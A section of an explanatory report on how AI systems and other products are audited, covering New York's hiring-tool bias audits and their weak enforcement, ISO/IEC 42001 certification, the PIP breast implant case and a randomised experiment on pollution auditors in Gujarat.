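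### What vendors and auditors claimed

Some companies and news outlets described the audits in much stronger terms than the data allowed. When the law took effect, some outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues give three examples of companies overstating their own audits.

| Tool | Public claim | What the published audit contained |
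|---|---|---|
| Sense's candidate screening | The audit had ensured that the features "are not influenced by any biases" | No figures for the number of applicants in each group or the number with missing data |
| Beamery's hiring software | Warden AI's dashboard marked every result green, meaning "clear" | Results from test data only |
| Eightfold's matching model | BABL AI found that the tool "passed" various audit standards | Results that left out the vast majority of applicants, because their race or sex was unknown |

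Sense's claim is the hardest to defend. The required calculations do not cover age or disability, and without the number of people in each group, a reader cannot tell whether a good ratio could be due to chance. Beamery's green results may describe the test accurately, but they do not show how the software treated real applicants.

BABL AI's verdict of "passed" has a better explanation, because the firm audits against the criteria of Lam and colleagues, which also cover governance. "Passed" can therefore mean that a company met those criteria rather than that its tool is unbiased. But a job applicant who reads "passed" next to "bias audit" will probably think the tool is fair.

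Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI gave a "failed" verdict. A company that failed might fix the problem before publishing or never publish the report, so this doesn't show that the firm is lenient. The researchers want public guidelines on how auditors turn results into a verdict, so that "passed" means the same thing in every report.

### The State Comptroller's review

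In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not followed its own formal procedure when it examined the audits, or consulted the city's technology office.

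In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. The 17 violations are only potential, and some companies may have had more than one, so the review does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

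The 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell and the ACLU. All had published an audit, so the review did not test how well DCWP finds employers that publish nothing, a group likely to include the worst offenders.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and the complaint system worked badly. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP's website invites people to report employers that use a tool without an audit, but applicants may not know about the tool, because an employer that ignores the law may not send the required notice.

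Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency is allowed to and rarely does. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions, while the Comptroller described them as rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to make sure that companies had fixed the problems.

In its reply, DCWP said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had focused on complaints because its resources were limited. An agency that seldom looks for violations has little basis for concluding that they are uncommon, even if its resources are as limited as it says. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations.

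DCWP declined to study why it receives so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, although it might look at some of them. Timko and Schmidt still expect more consistent enforcement if DCWP keeps its other promises. That is plausible for employers that have published audits, but less so for those that haven't. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with DCWP before using a tool, which would give the agency a list to check against.

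### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become more forceful this year. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale says algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. On 30 September, Levine spoke about the city's approach to AI at an event announced in New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he emphasised enforcing existing laws.

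The city also has a new data research division, which helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The same analytical skills would help investigators check bias audits, which requires recalculating ratios and spotting missing or duplicated data.

News outlets do not appear to have reported any fine or settlement under Local Law 144 in 2026, though DCWP may have resolved cases without publicity. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins, still cited the Comptroller's December review as the notable development under the law.

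## How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, concerns how an organisation manages its AI, whereas New York's bias audit reports how a hiring tool treated different groups. Before issuing a certificate, a certifier checks whether the organisation has an AI management system (the policies, roles, risk processes and controls it uses to govern its AI) and whether staff follow it. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could apply for certification because it makes AI, and the employer could apply because it uses AI.

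### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), which is identical to the international text, sets out the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. These clauses share a structure with ISO's standards on quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those standards can adapt many of its procedures.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the vendor might show an auditor |
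|---|---|---|
| 4, context | Determine its role, whose expectations matter and what the management system covers | A scope document that names the ranking tool and the team that builds it |
| 5, leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the name of the person who reports on it to the board |
| 6, planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and set objectives | A risk register that includes low rankings for older applicants |
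| 7, support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | The engineers' training records |
| 8, operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess risks at set intervals and when something significant changes | A risk assessment from before the last major release |
| 9, performance evaluation | Monitor the system, audit it internally and have top management review it | An internal audit report and the minutes of the review |
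| 10, improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A record of why one release skipped its bias test, and what changed afterwards |

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. The vendor must assess how each risk could affect the company, individuals and society, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it writes itself. Its own managers approve the risks that remain.

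The vendor must also assess how the tool could affect people, both when used as intended and when misused in foreseeable ways, such as when recruiters treat its ranking as final. The vendor must document this assessment but can decide whether to share it outside the company.

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, covering topics that range from data and suppliers to information for users. One control is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's AI, and another gives outsiders a way to report harm. No control is compulsory in every case. The organisation compares the list with its own risks, adds other controls if needed, and records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, with reasons for including or excluding each control. An employer that only buys AI tools, for example, could reasonably exclude several controls on development. Two certified companies may therefore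 have quite different controls.

### A testing control with no pass mark

Control A.6.2.4, on testing, requires the organisation to choose its own methods for verifying and validating the AI system, document them, and state when and how staff should apply them. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. The control sets no error rate, sample size or fairness measure.

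Suppose one vendor releases its tool only if at least 95% of the CVs that recruiters judged qualified appear in the top half of the ranking, while a competitor requires 60%. Both have defined a measure and a criterion, so both can satisfy the control. The standard likewise defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements for the data.

The control still lets an auditor check whether the competitor followed its own rule. If the competitor released a version that scored 55%, the auditor can record a failure to meet the standard. The auditor could also ask why a company that rated unfair rejection as a serious risk accepted 60%. But the answer has to satisfy only the company's own risk criteria, and the auditor has no outside figure to compare with the 60%.

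ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error rate for AI systems because the same standard has to suit a hospital's scan software, a bank's chatbot and a factory's sensors, and no single rate would make sense for all three. A buyer who wants to know how well a certified company's tool works must therefore ask for the test results.

### From scope to certificate

The applicant first decides which part of its organisation to put forward for certification. This can be a single department, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group. The "top management" whose commitment the auditors look for is then the management of that department. The consortium adds that a new company might obtain certification before it is fully operational, if its procedures are in place. Auditors would then have few records to show whether anybody follows those procedures.

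Certifiers follow two further standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 for AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from an Indian accreditation board, reproduces much of both. Under these standards, the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The vendor could not get only its support desk certified and leave out the engineers who train the ranking model, but it could leave out a different product.

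Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, as confidential. If the certifier concludes that it cannot do an adequate audit without that information, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. Otherwise, the audit goes ahead. Certified companies may therefore differ in whether they gave auditors access to their code.

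In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, mostly from documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They then judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. If the vendor has never carried out an internal audit, the auditors would probably raise this in stage 1, and the vendor could fix it before it counted against them.

Stage 2 tests whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. At the vendor, they might ask for the bias tests from several releases and ask an engineer what she does when a test fails. The certifier ERM CVS, describing its service in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, says stage 2 includes checking whether the management system matches the AI systems the client has deployed. An auditor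 can check this without running the software, by examining records and talking to the people who operate it.

Sampling limits what stage 2 can find. Suppose the vendor made 40 releases last year and skipped the bias test on four of them. If the auditors choose five releases at random, the chance that all five had the test is

(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

They would more likely than not miss the problem. If they sampled ten releases, the chance of missing it would fall to 30%. NABCB's checklist requires auditors to tell the client that they worked from a sample and to include a disclaimer in the report. The report is normally confidential to the client, so a buyer who sees only the certificate does not learn the sample size.

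When auditors find that the organisation has failed to meet a requirement, they record a *nonconformity* and the evidence for it. They must not suggest a solution, because they would later have to judge their own advice. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformities, but it only needs to accept a plan for correcting minor ones. If it can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.

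Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify. That person reviews the auditors' reasoning but relies on the evidence the auditors collected.

### Surveillance and renewal

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the renewal year, and the first must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always include complaints, internal audits, recent changes and earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, the certifier carries out a renewal audit, which again covers the whole system.

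Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced accredited certification in November 2024 for four AI services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later it reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. This is evidence that the management system was still running and that the auditors saw no breach in what they examined, but it does not measure how often Amazon Transcribe transcribes a word incorrectly.

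The certifier agrees the dates of ordinary audits with the client in advance, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare, as the French maker of PIP breast implants had before its inspections. The certifier may also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint, which anyone can make. If an employer told the certifier that the vendor ignored reports of biased rankings, the certifier would have to consider whether the management system was working. The certifier must suspend a certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, and withdraw it or reduce its scope if the client does not fix the problems in time.

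### Who audits the auditors

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate organisations do that, and their clients pay them. To protect certifiers' independence, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids them to sell management-system consultancy or to perform internal audits for clients they certify. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for AI. It bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from outsourcing the audits. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but clients can still shop around for a lenient certifier, as vendors can with notified bodies.

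ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum experience and training for auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Each also needs 24 hours of training on auditing AI management systems and recent experience of either ten audit days or three management-system audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias and impact assessment. It can bring in technical experts to advise the auditors, but these experts do not act as auditors.

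One year of AI-related work is a low requirement. Someone with that much experience can probably check that a vendor ran its tests and that the right manager approved the results, but may not notice when the same applicants appear in both the training and the test data.

A certifier can undercut its competitors by spending less time on an audit. ISO/IEC 42006 contains a method for calculating the minimum time, which, according to the AIQI Consortium, depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system. The certifier may divide that time among the team as it likes but may not reduce the total, and it must add time to evaluate corrective actions where necessary.

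Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, check whether certifiers follow these rules. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of ANAB's own among its requirements for certifiers. On NABCB's checklist, for example, the certifier states which of its documents meets each requirement, and the board's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. Staff from an accreditation body may also observe a certifier's audits.

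ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the AI-specific rules for certification audits, came out after the first certificates were issued. AWS had announced its certification eight months earlier. Until the end of 2027, the new standard lets someone lead an audit team after three audits of information security management instead of three of AI management. This was probably unavoidable, since nobody could have audited to ISO/IEC 42001 before it existed. Still, the person who led an early audit may have known far more about information security than about machine learning.

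A company without accreditation can also audit clients and issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It may do careful work, but no accreditation body has checked its competence, its independence or the time it spends on audits. A buyer should therefore find out which body accredited the certifier and whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier might be accredited only for another standard. Accredited certifiers must confirm the status and scope of a certificate to anyone who asks, except in rare cases such as a security risk.

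### What a certificate covers

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a Californian software company, shows how much a scope statement can contain. The certificate runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. It covers the management system that supports all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including its AI agents and features in Automation 360 and Process Discovery. The scope includes models the company built and language models it obtains through Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as long as the products run on cloud systems that Automation Anywhere manages. Software that customers run on their own servers appears to be outside the scope.

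The only location listed on the certificate is the head office in San Jose. Development, data science, security and several other technical functions there are fully included, while senior management, human resources, legal and customer support have "restricted" inclusion, a term the certificate doesn't explain. It cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025, but doesn't list the controls in it. A customer would have to ask for that statement to find out whether Automation Anywhere adopted the control on testing.

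The certificate contains no information about how any model behaves, and no accuracy figure, test result or model version. Under its small print, the certificate must "in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, even those within the scope, although many buyers would infer that they are. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certificates to state that they do not authorise labelling of products or services. If Automation Anywhere wrote "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a product, A-LIGN would have to act against it.

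Scope matters just as much when a company sells many products. Workday's *Our compliance programme* page lists a dozen product areas under ISO/IEC 42001, including payroll, talent management and human capital management. HiredScore, the company's AI recruiting product, is not on that list, though it is on the one for information security certification. Workday may group its products differently in the two lists, but an employer considering HiredScore should check the certificate before relying on it. Workday (2025) said in publicity that the certification "directly addresses any concerns" about how the company identifies and mitigates AI risks to human rights and safety. That claim is too strong even for the listed products, since an auditor can confirm that a process for finding risks exists without confirming that it found the important ones.

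AI developers also seek certification. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can support a claim that such testing takes place, but it cannot establish that Claude, the company's AI model, behaves as intended, because the standard does not define what behaviour is good enough.

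Anthropic's public pages describe the scope less clearly than A-LIGN's certificate does. An Anthropic help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work lists ISO/IEC 42001 and sends users of the consumer versions to a different article. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification without naming any product. A customer who needs to know which teams and products the auditors examined should read the certificate, which Anthropic offers through its online trust centre.

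Certifiers try to limit how far others may rely on their work. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025), for ISO/IEC 42001, disclaims liability for losses caused by reliance on it, except to someone who has a contract with LRQA for the information. An employer who bought a tool because of such a certificate would probably have no such contract. Ernst & Young CertifyPoint went further on a 2023 certificate for a different standard, on personal data in the cloud. It stated that, because certification relies on samples, the certificate offers no assurance about the organisation's performance against the standard.

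### Why the certificate gives no presumption of conformity

ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to confuse with EN 18286, the European standard on quality management under the AI Act, because both cover an organisation's procedures, including those for data, testing and monitoring. But EN 18286 is meant to help providers meet Article 17 of the Act, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that provides or uses AI, and the organisation sets many of the goals itself. The AIQI Consortium similarly distinguishes a standard about organisational practices from a law aimed at individual AI systems and their safety as products.

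The difference matters when a company decides how much risk to accept. Suppose the vendor's managers know that its tool ranks some older applicants too low, but accept this because a fix would delay the next release. Under ISO/IEC 42001, they could approve the remaining risk if it met the company's own criteria. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority could disagree and order the vendor to correct the tool. The vendor can also exclude an Annex A control if it justifies the exclusion, but it must still meet any legal duty that applies to it.

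ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because, unlike EN 18286, it is not a harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal. In March 2026, the European standards body CEN approved the international text unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, according to iTeh's *Information technology* page. The "EN" prefix means that it is now a European standard, but does not give it legal effect under the AI Act.

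A vendor can still reuse much of the work. BSI (2026), which sells certification, presented a chart that lists ISO/IEC 42001 controls alongside articles of the Act on the same topics, such as data preparation with Article 10 and monitoring with Article 72. The chart helps vendors find relevant paperwork, but the requirements can differ even when the topic is the same. The control on data preparation lets the company choose its own criteria, while Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management-system audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

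A hiring software vendor that applies EN 18286 is legally presumed to have a compliant quality management system, even if no outsider has checked it. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires an outside audit but gives the vendor no such presumption. An employer could sensibly ask for both, along with the tool's test results.

### Do certified organisations behave better?

ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on the environment offer some evidence, since these older management-system standards use similar audits and also let organisations set many of their own targets. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell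 slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but better-run firms may still have been more likely to adopt the standard. The results cover business success and working conditions, so they do not show that customers received better products.

Researchers have studied whether ISO 14001 reduces the harm it targets. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions, past compliance and the fact that facilities choose whether to seek certification. These statistical adjustments are less convincing than a randomised trial, but the finding suggests that a management system can change what a facility does even when the standard sets no emission limit.

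Boiral (2007) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, based on case studies of nine certified organisations. He found that much of the compliance was ceremonial, with documents that satisfied the auditors but had little connection with daily work. Nine cases can't show how common this is. The findings are also compatible with the pollution results, because certified facilities can improve on average even if some change only their paperwork.

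ISO/IEC 42001 may not have the same average effect. Factory managers can measure their emissions, and regulators already require many of them to report the figures. Few AI vendors publish comparable figures for wrongful rejections or missed tumours, so a company can more easily improve its documents without anyone noticing that its systems have stayed the same. To test the standard as Potoski and Prakash tested ISO 14001, researchers would need error rates or incident counts from certified and uncertified companies, from before and after certification. They have also had little time to collect such data, because the standard appeared in December 2023 and even the earliest certificates are only now reaching the end of their first three-year cycle.

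## What audits of breast implants and factories show

Few people have checked whether AI audits match what the audited systems do, but older kinds of audit have a longer record. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality system. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured how much more accurate the auditors' reports became.

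### What TÜV Rheinland examined

PIP chose the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit its design. TÜV Rheinland certified the design of PIP's silicone implants in March 2004. The design file named a gel made by the American supplier NuSil.

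The notified body therefore had to judge the design from a file and check that PIP's quality system would produce implants that matched that design. EU law allowed it to make unannounced visits and have products tested. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) recounts that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, and never ordered an inspection of the implants during that period.

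By the same account, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records either, but the French courts found otherwise. Auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department several times from November 2004.

### How PIP hid the gel

PIP started using an unapproved gel in October 2002. It deleted purchases of that gel from its computerised records, and employees hid the gel whenever they learned an audit was coming. The files PIP gave the auditors described production with the approved gel.

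But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. These purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, although it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year. TÜV Rheinland's auditors were at the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004.

The French health products agency discovered the substitution when it inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation that month, and French courts later convicted its managers of fraud and aggravated deception. A lawyer for the victims said there were 400,000 worldwide, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*.

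Monitoring after sale might not have exposed the fraud much sooner. TÜV Rheinland argued in court, citing a report by the French authorities, that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a rate typical of the industry. The rate rose noticeably only at the end of 2009.

Testing the product would have been far more effective. If half the implants in a warehouse contain the wrong gel and an auditor picks five at random for analysis, the chance of finding at least one bad implant is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In 2004 the share of PIP's implants with the wrong gel was probably much higher than half, unless the company had a large stock of old gel. An auditor needs thousands of tests to show that a failure is rare, but can catch a manufacturer substituting a material on this scale with a handful, as long as the auditor picks the samples and the manufacturer has no time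 to prepare them.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that announced visits were enough when nothing had aroused suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

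The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But it did have to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one.

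That made the outcome depend on what counted as evidence. Applying the test in 2018, the Cour de cassation ruled that the auditors should have investigated further because they claimed to have checked PIP's raw material records (Jones Day, 2019). The court overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour and sent the case to Paris for a new hearing.

On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. The missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the gel only when it expected auditors. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

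A second ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes other warning signs. Auditors had repeatedly found significant departures from PIP's approved procedures for sterilisation and complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The court also faulted TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which carried out much of the work, for growing steadily closer to PIP.

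The courts disagreed about when TÜV Rheinland's liability began. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence dated it from April 2001, before the fraud started, and the Paris court from September 2006, almost two years after auditors could have noticed that PIP was buying no approved gel. The Cour de cassation found both positions self-contradictory and sent the question of compensation to a court in Lyon. This is why Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* could report that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability, while the company emphasised that the court had quashed all or part of the judgments against it.

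### TÜV Rheinland's defence

TÜV Rheinland says it was a victim of PIP, and French criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded it. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company says that PIP systematically concealed every sign of the other gel, and that a notified body's role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products".

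In court, TÜV Rheinland argued that the missing purchases were hard to spot. PIP bought many raw materials, including seven other NuSil gels. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how many implants of the relevant type PIP had made, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland said auditors work from samples and would attempt this check only if they already suspected the gel.

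The defence is persuasive about product testing, which the directive permitted but did not generally require. It is weaker on the purchasing records. Old stock might explain a year of low purchases, but even an auditor who does not suspect fraud should ask how a factory can make 20,000 implants without buying any filling.

### What changed in EU law

The European Commission responded with a recommendation that set benchmarks for assessments and unannounced audits, because practice differed between notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 then made several of these checks compulsory. Under its Annex IX, a notified body must audit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. For devices in the highest risk class, surveillance must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of the quantities bought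 with the number of devices made, which would have caught PIP in 2004.

These rules reflect the fact that an audit of documents does not test the product. Even if PIP's quality manual was sound and its design file described a safe implant, the implants it sold could still contain something else.

An AI vendor could make a similar substitution. Suppose the company that supplies an arena's face recognition software gets a certificate for one model and later runs a smaller one on its servers to save on computing costs. The technical file still describes the certified model, so an assessor who reads the file and interviews the engineers might not notice the change. Running a few thousand reference photographs through the live system could show that its error rates no longer match the certified model's. The vendor's computing bills might also reveal the switch, since a company might falsify its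 test reports without thinking to falsify its bills.

Testing the product matters even when the vendor is honest. If a vendor wrongly believes its hiring tool is fair, an auditor will find no hidden record that contradicts the file.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The PIP case cannot show how much an auditor's findings depend on who pays. TÜV Rheinland's auditors may have played down problems to keep a client, because they trusted people they had known for years, or because they misjudged the problems. A randomised experiment can separate the effect of incentives from other explanations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one with Gujarat's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

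Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules contained safeguards that people often propose for AI audits. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

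Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

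- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

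Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### How the auditors' reports changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the false reports placed the plant just under the limit, where it would attract little attention.

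| Plants with particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such reports by about 80%, though the remaining gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some continued.

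Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them. Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, making the reform look more effective than it was, but that cannot explain a difference within the same firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

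The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up only when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half.

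### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no randomised comparison isolates that effect.

The parts probably depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and invent the readings. If somebody checks their work but plants still choose them, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor has to skip some of the work.

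The repeat checks did not need to be frequent. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, and an auditor invents one reading at each of ten plants, the chance that at least one invented reading will be rechecked is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and yields about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over time. Gujarat adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015.

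### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor

When a firm chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to report what the firm wants. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict exists in every market for third-party audits, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The main AI schemes work the same way, except for some assessments under the AI Act.

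An auditor's reputation can work against this pressure. If customers ignore certificates from lenient firms, a strict auditor's approval is worth paying more for. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more when a few large firms dominate a market, but think recent American financial history shows that reputation is not enough without oversight. The effect of reputation also depends on who wants the report. A hospital that commissions a test of scan software before buying it wants to know about missed tumours, but an employer that needs a bias audit to keep using a tool it already likes may be satisfied with any auditor the law accepts.

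The Gujarat results show that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence can all fail when the client chooses the auditor. New York has none of these three safeguards for its bias auditors. The results don't establish how many AI auditors skew their findings, because the study covered one industry-heavy region, and a bias auditor may be more honest than a pollution auditor who charges less than the measurements cost.

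### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Repeat checks should be easier for software than for factory emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, so a different reading ten days later does not prove that the first auditor lied. If a vendor keeps a copy of the audited version of its hiring tool, a second auditor can run the same 3,000 CVs through it and expect the same scores, or nearly the same if the tool has some randomness. The extra cost is small enough to repeat every test instead of one in five. The second auditor needs access to both the same version and the same data. If the vendor has updated the tool and deleted the old version, the original result cannot be rechecked this way.

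Pollution auditors also had a legal limit for each substance and a standard way to measure it. AI auditors often have neither, so they can please a client by choosing a flattering measure or data set, and repeating the same test would confirm the result. Assigning auditors at random would reduce their motive to do this, but a recheck would detect it only if the rules fixed the measure and the data in advance.

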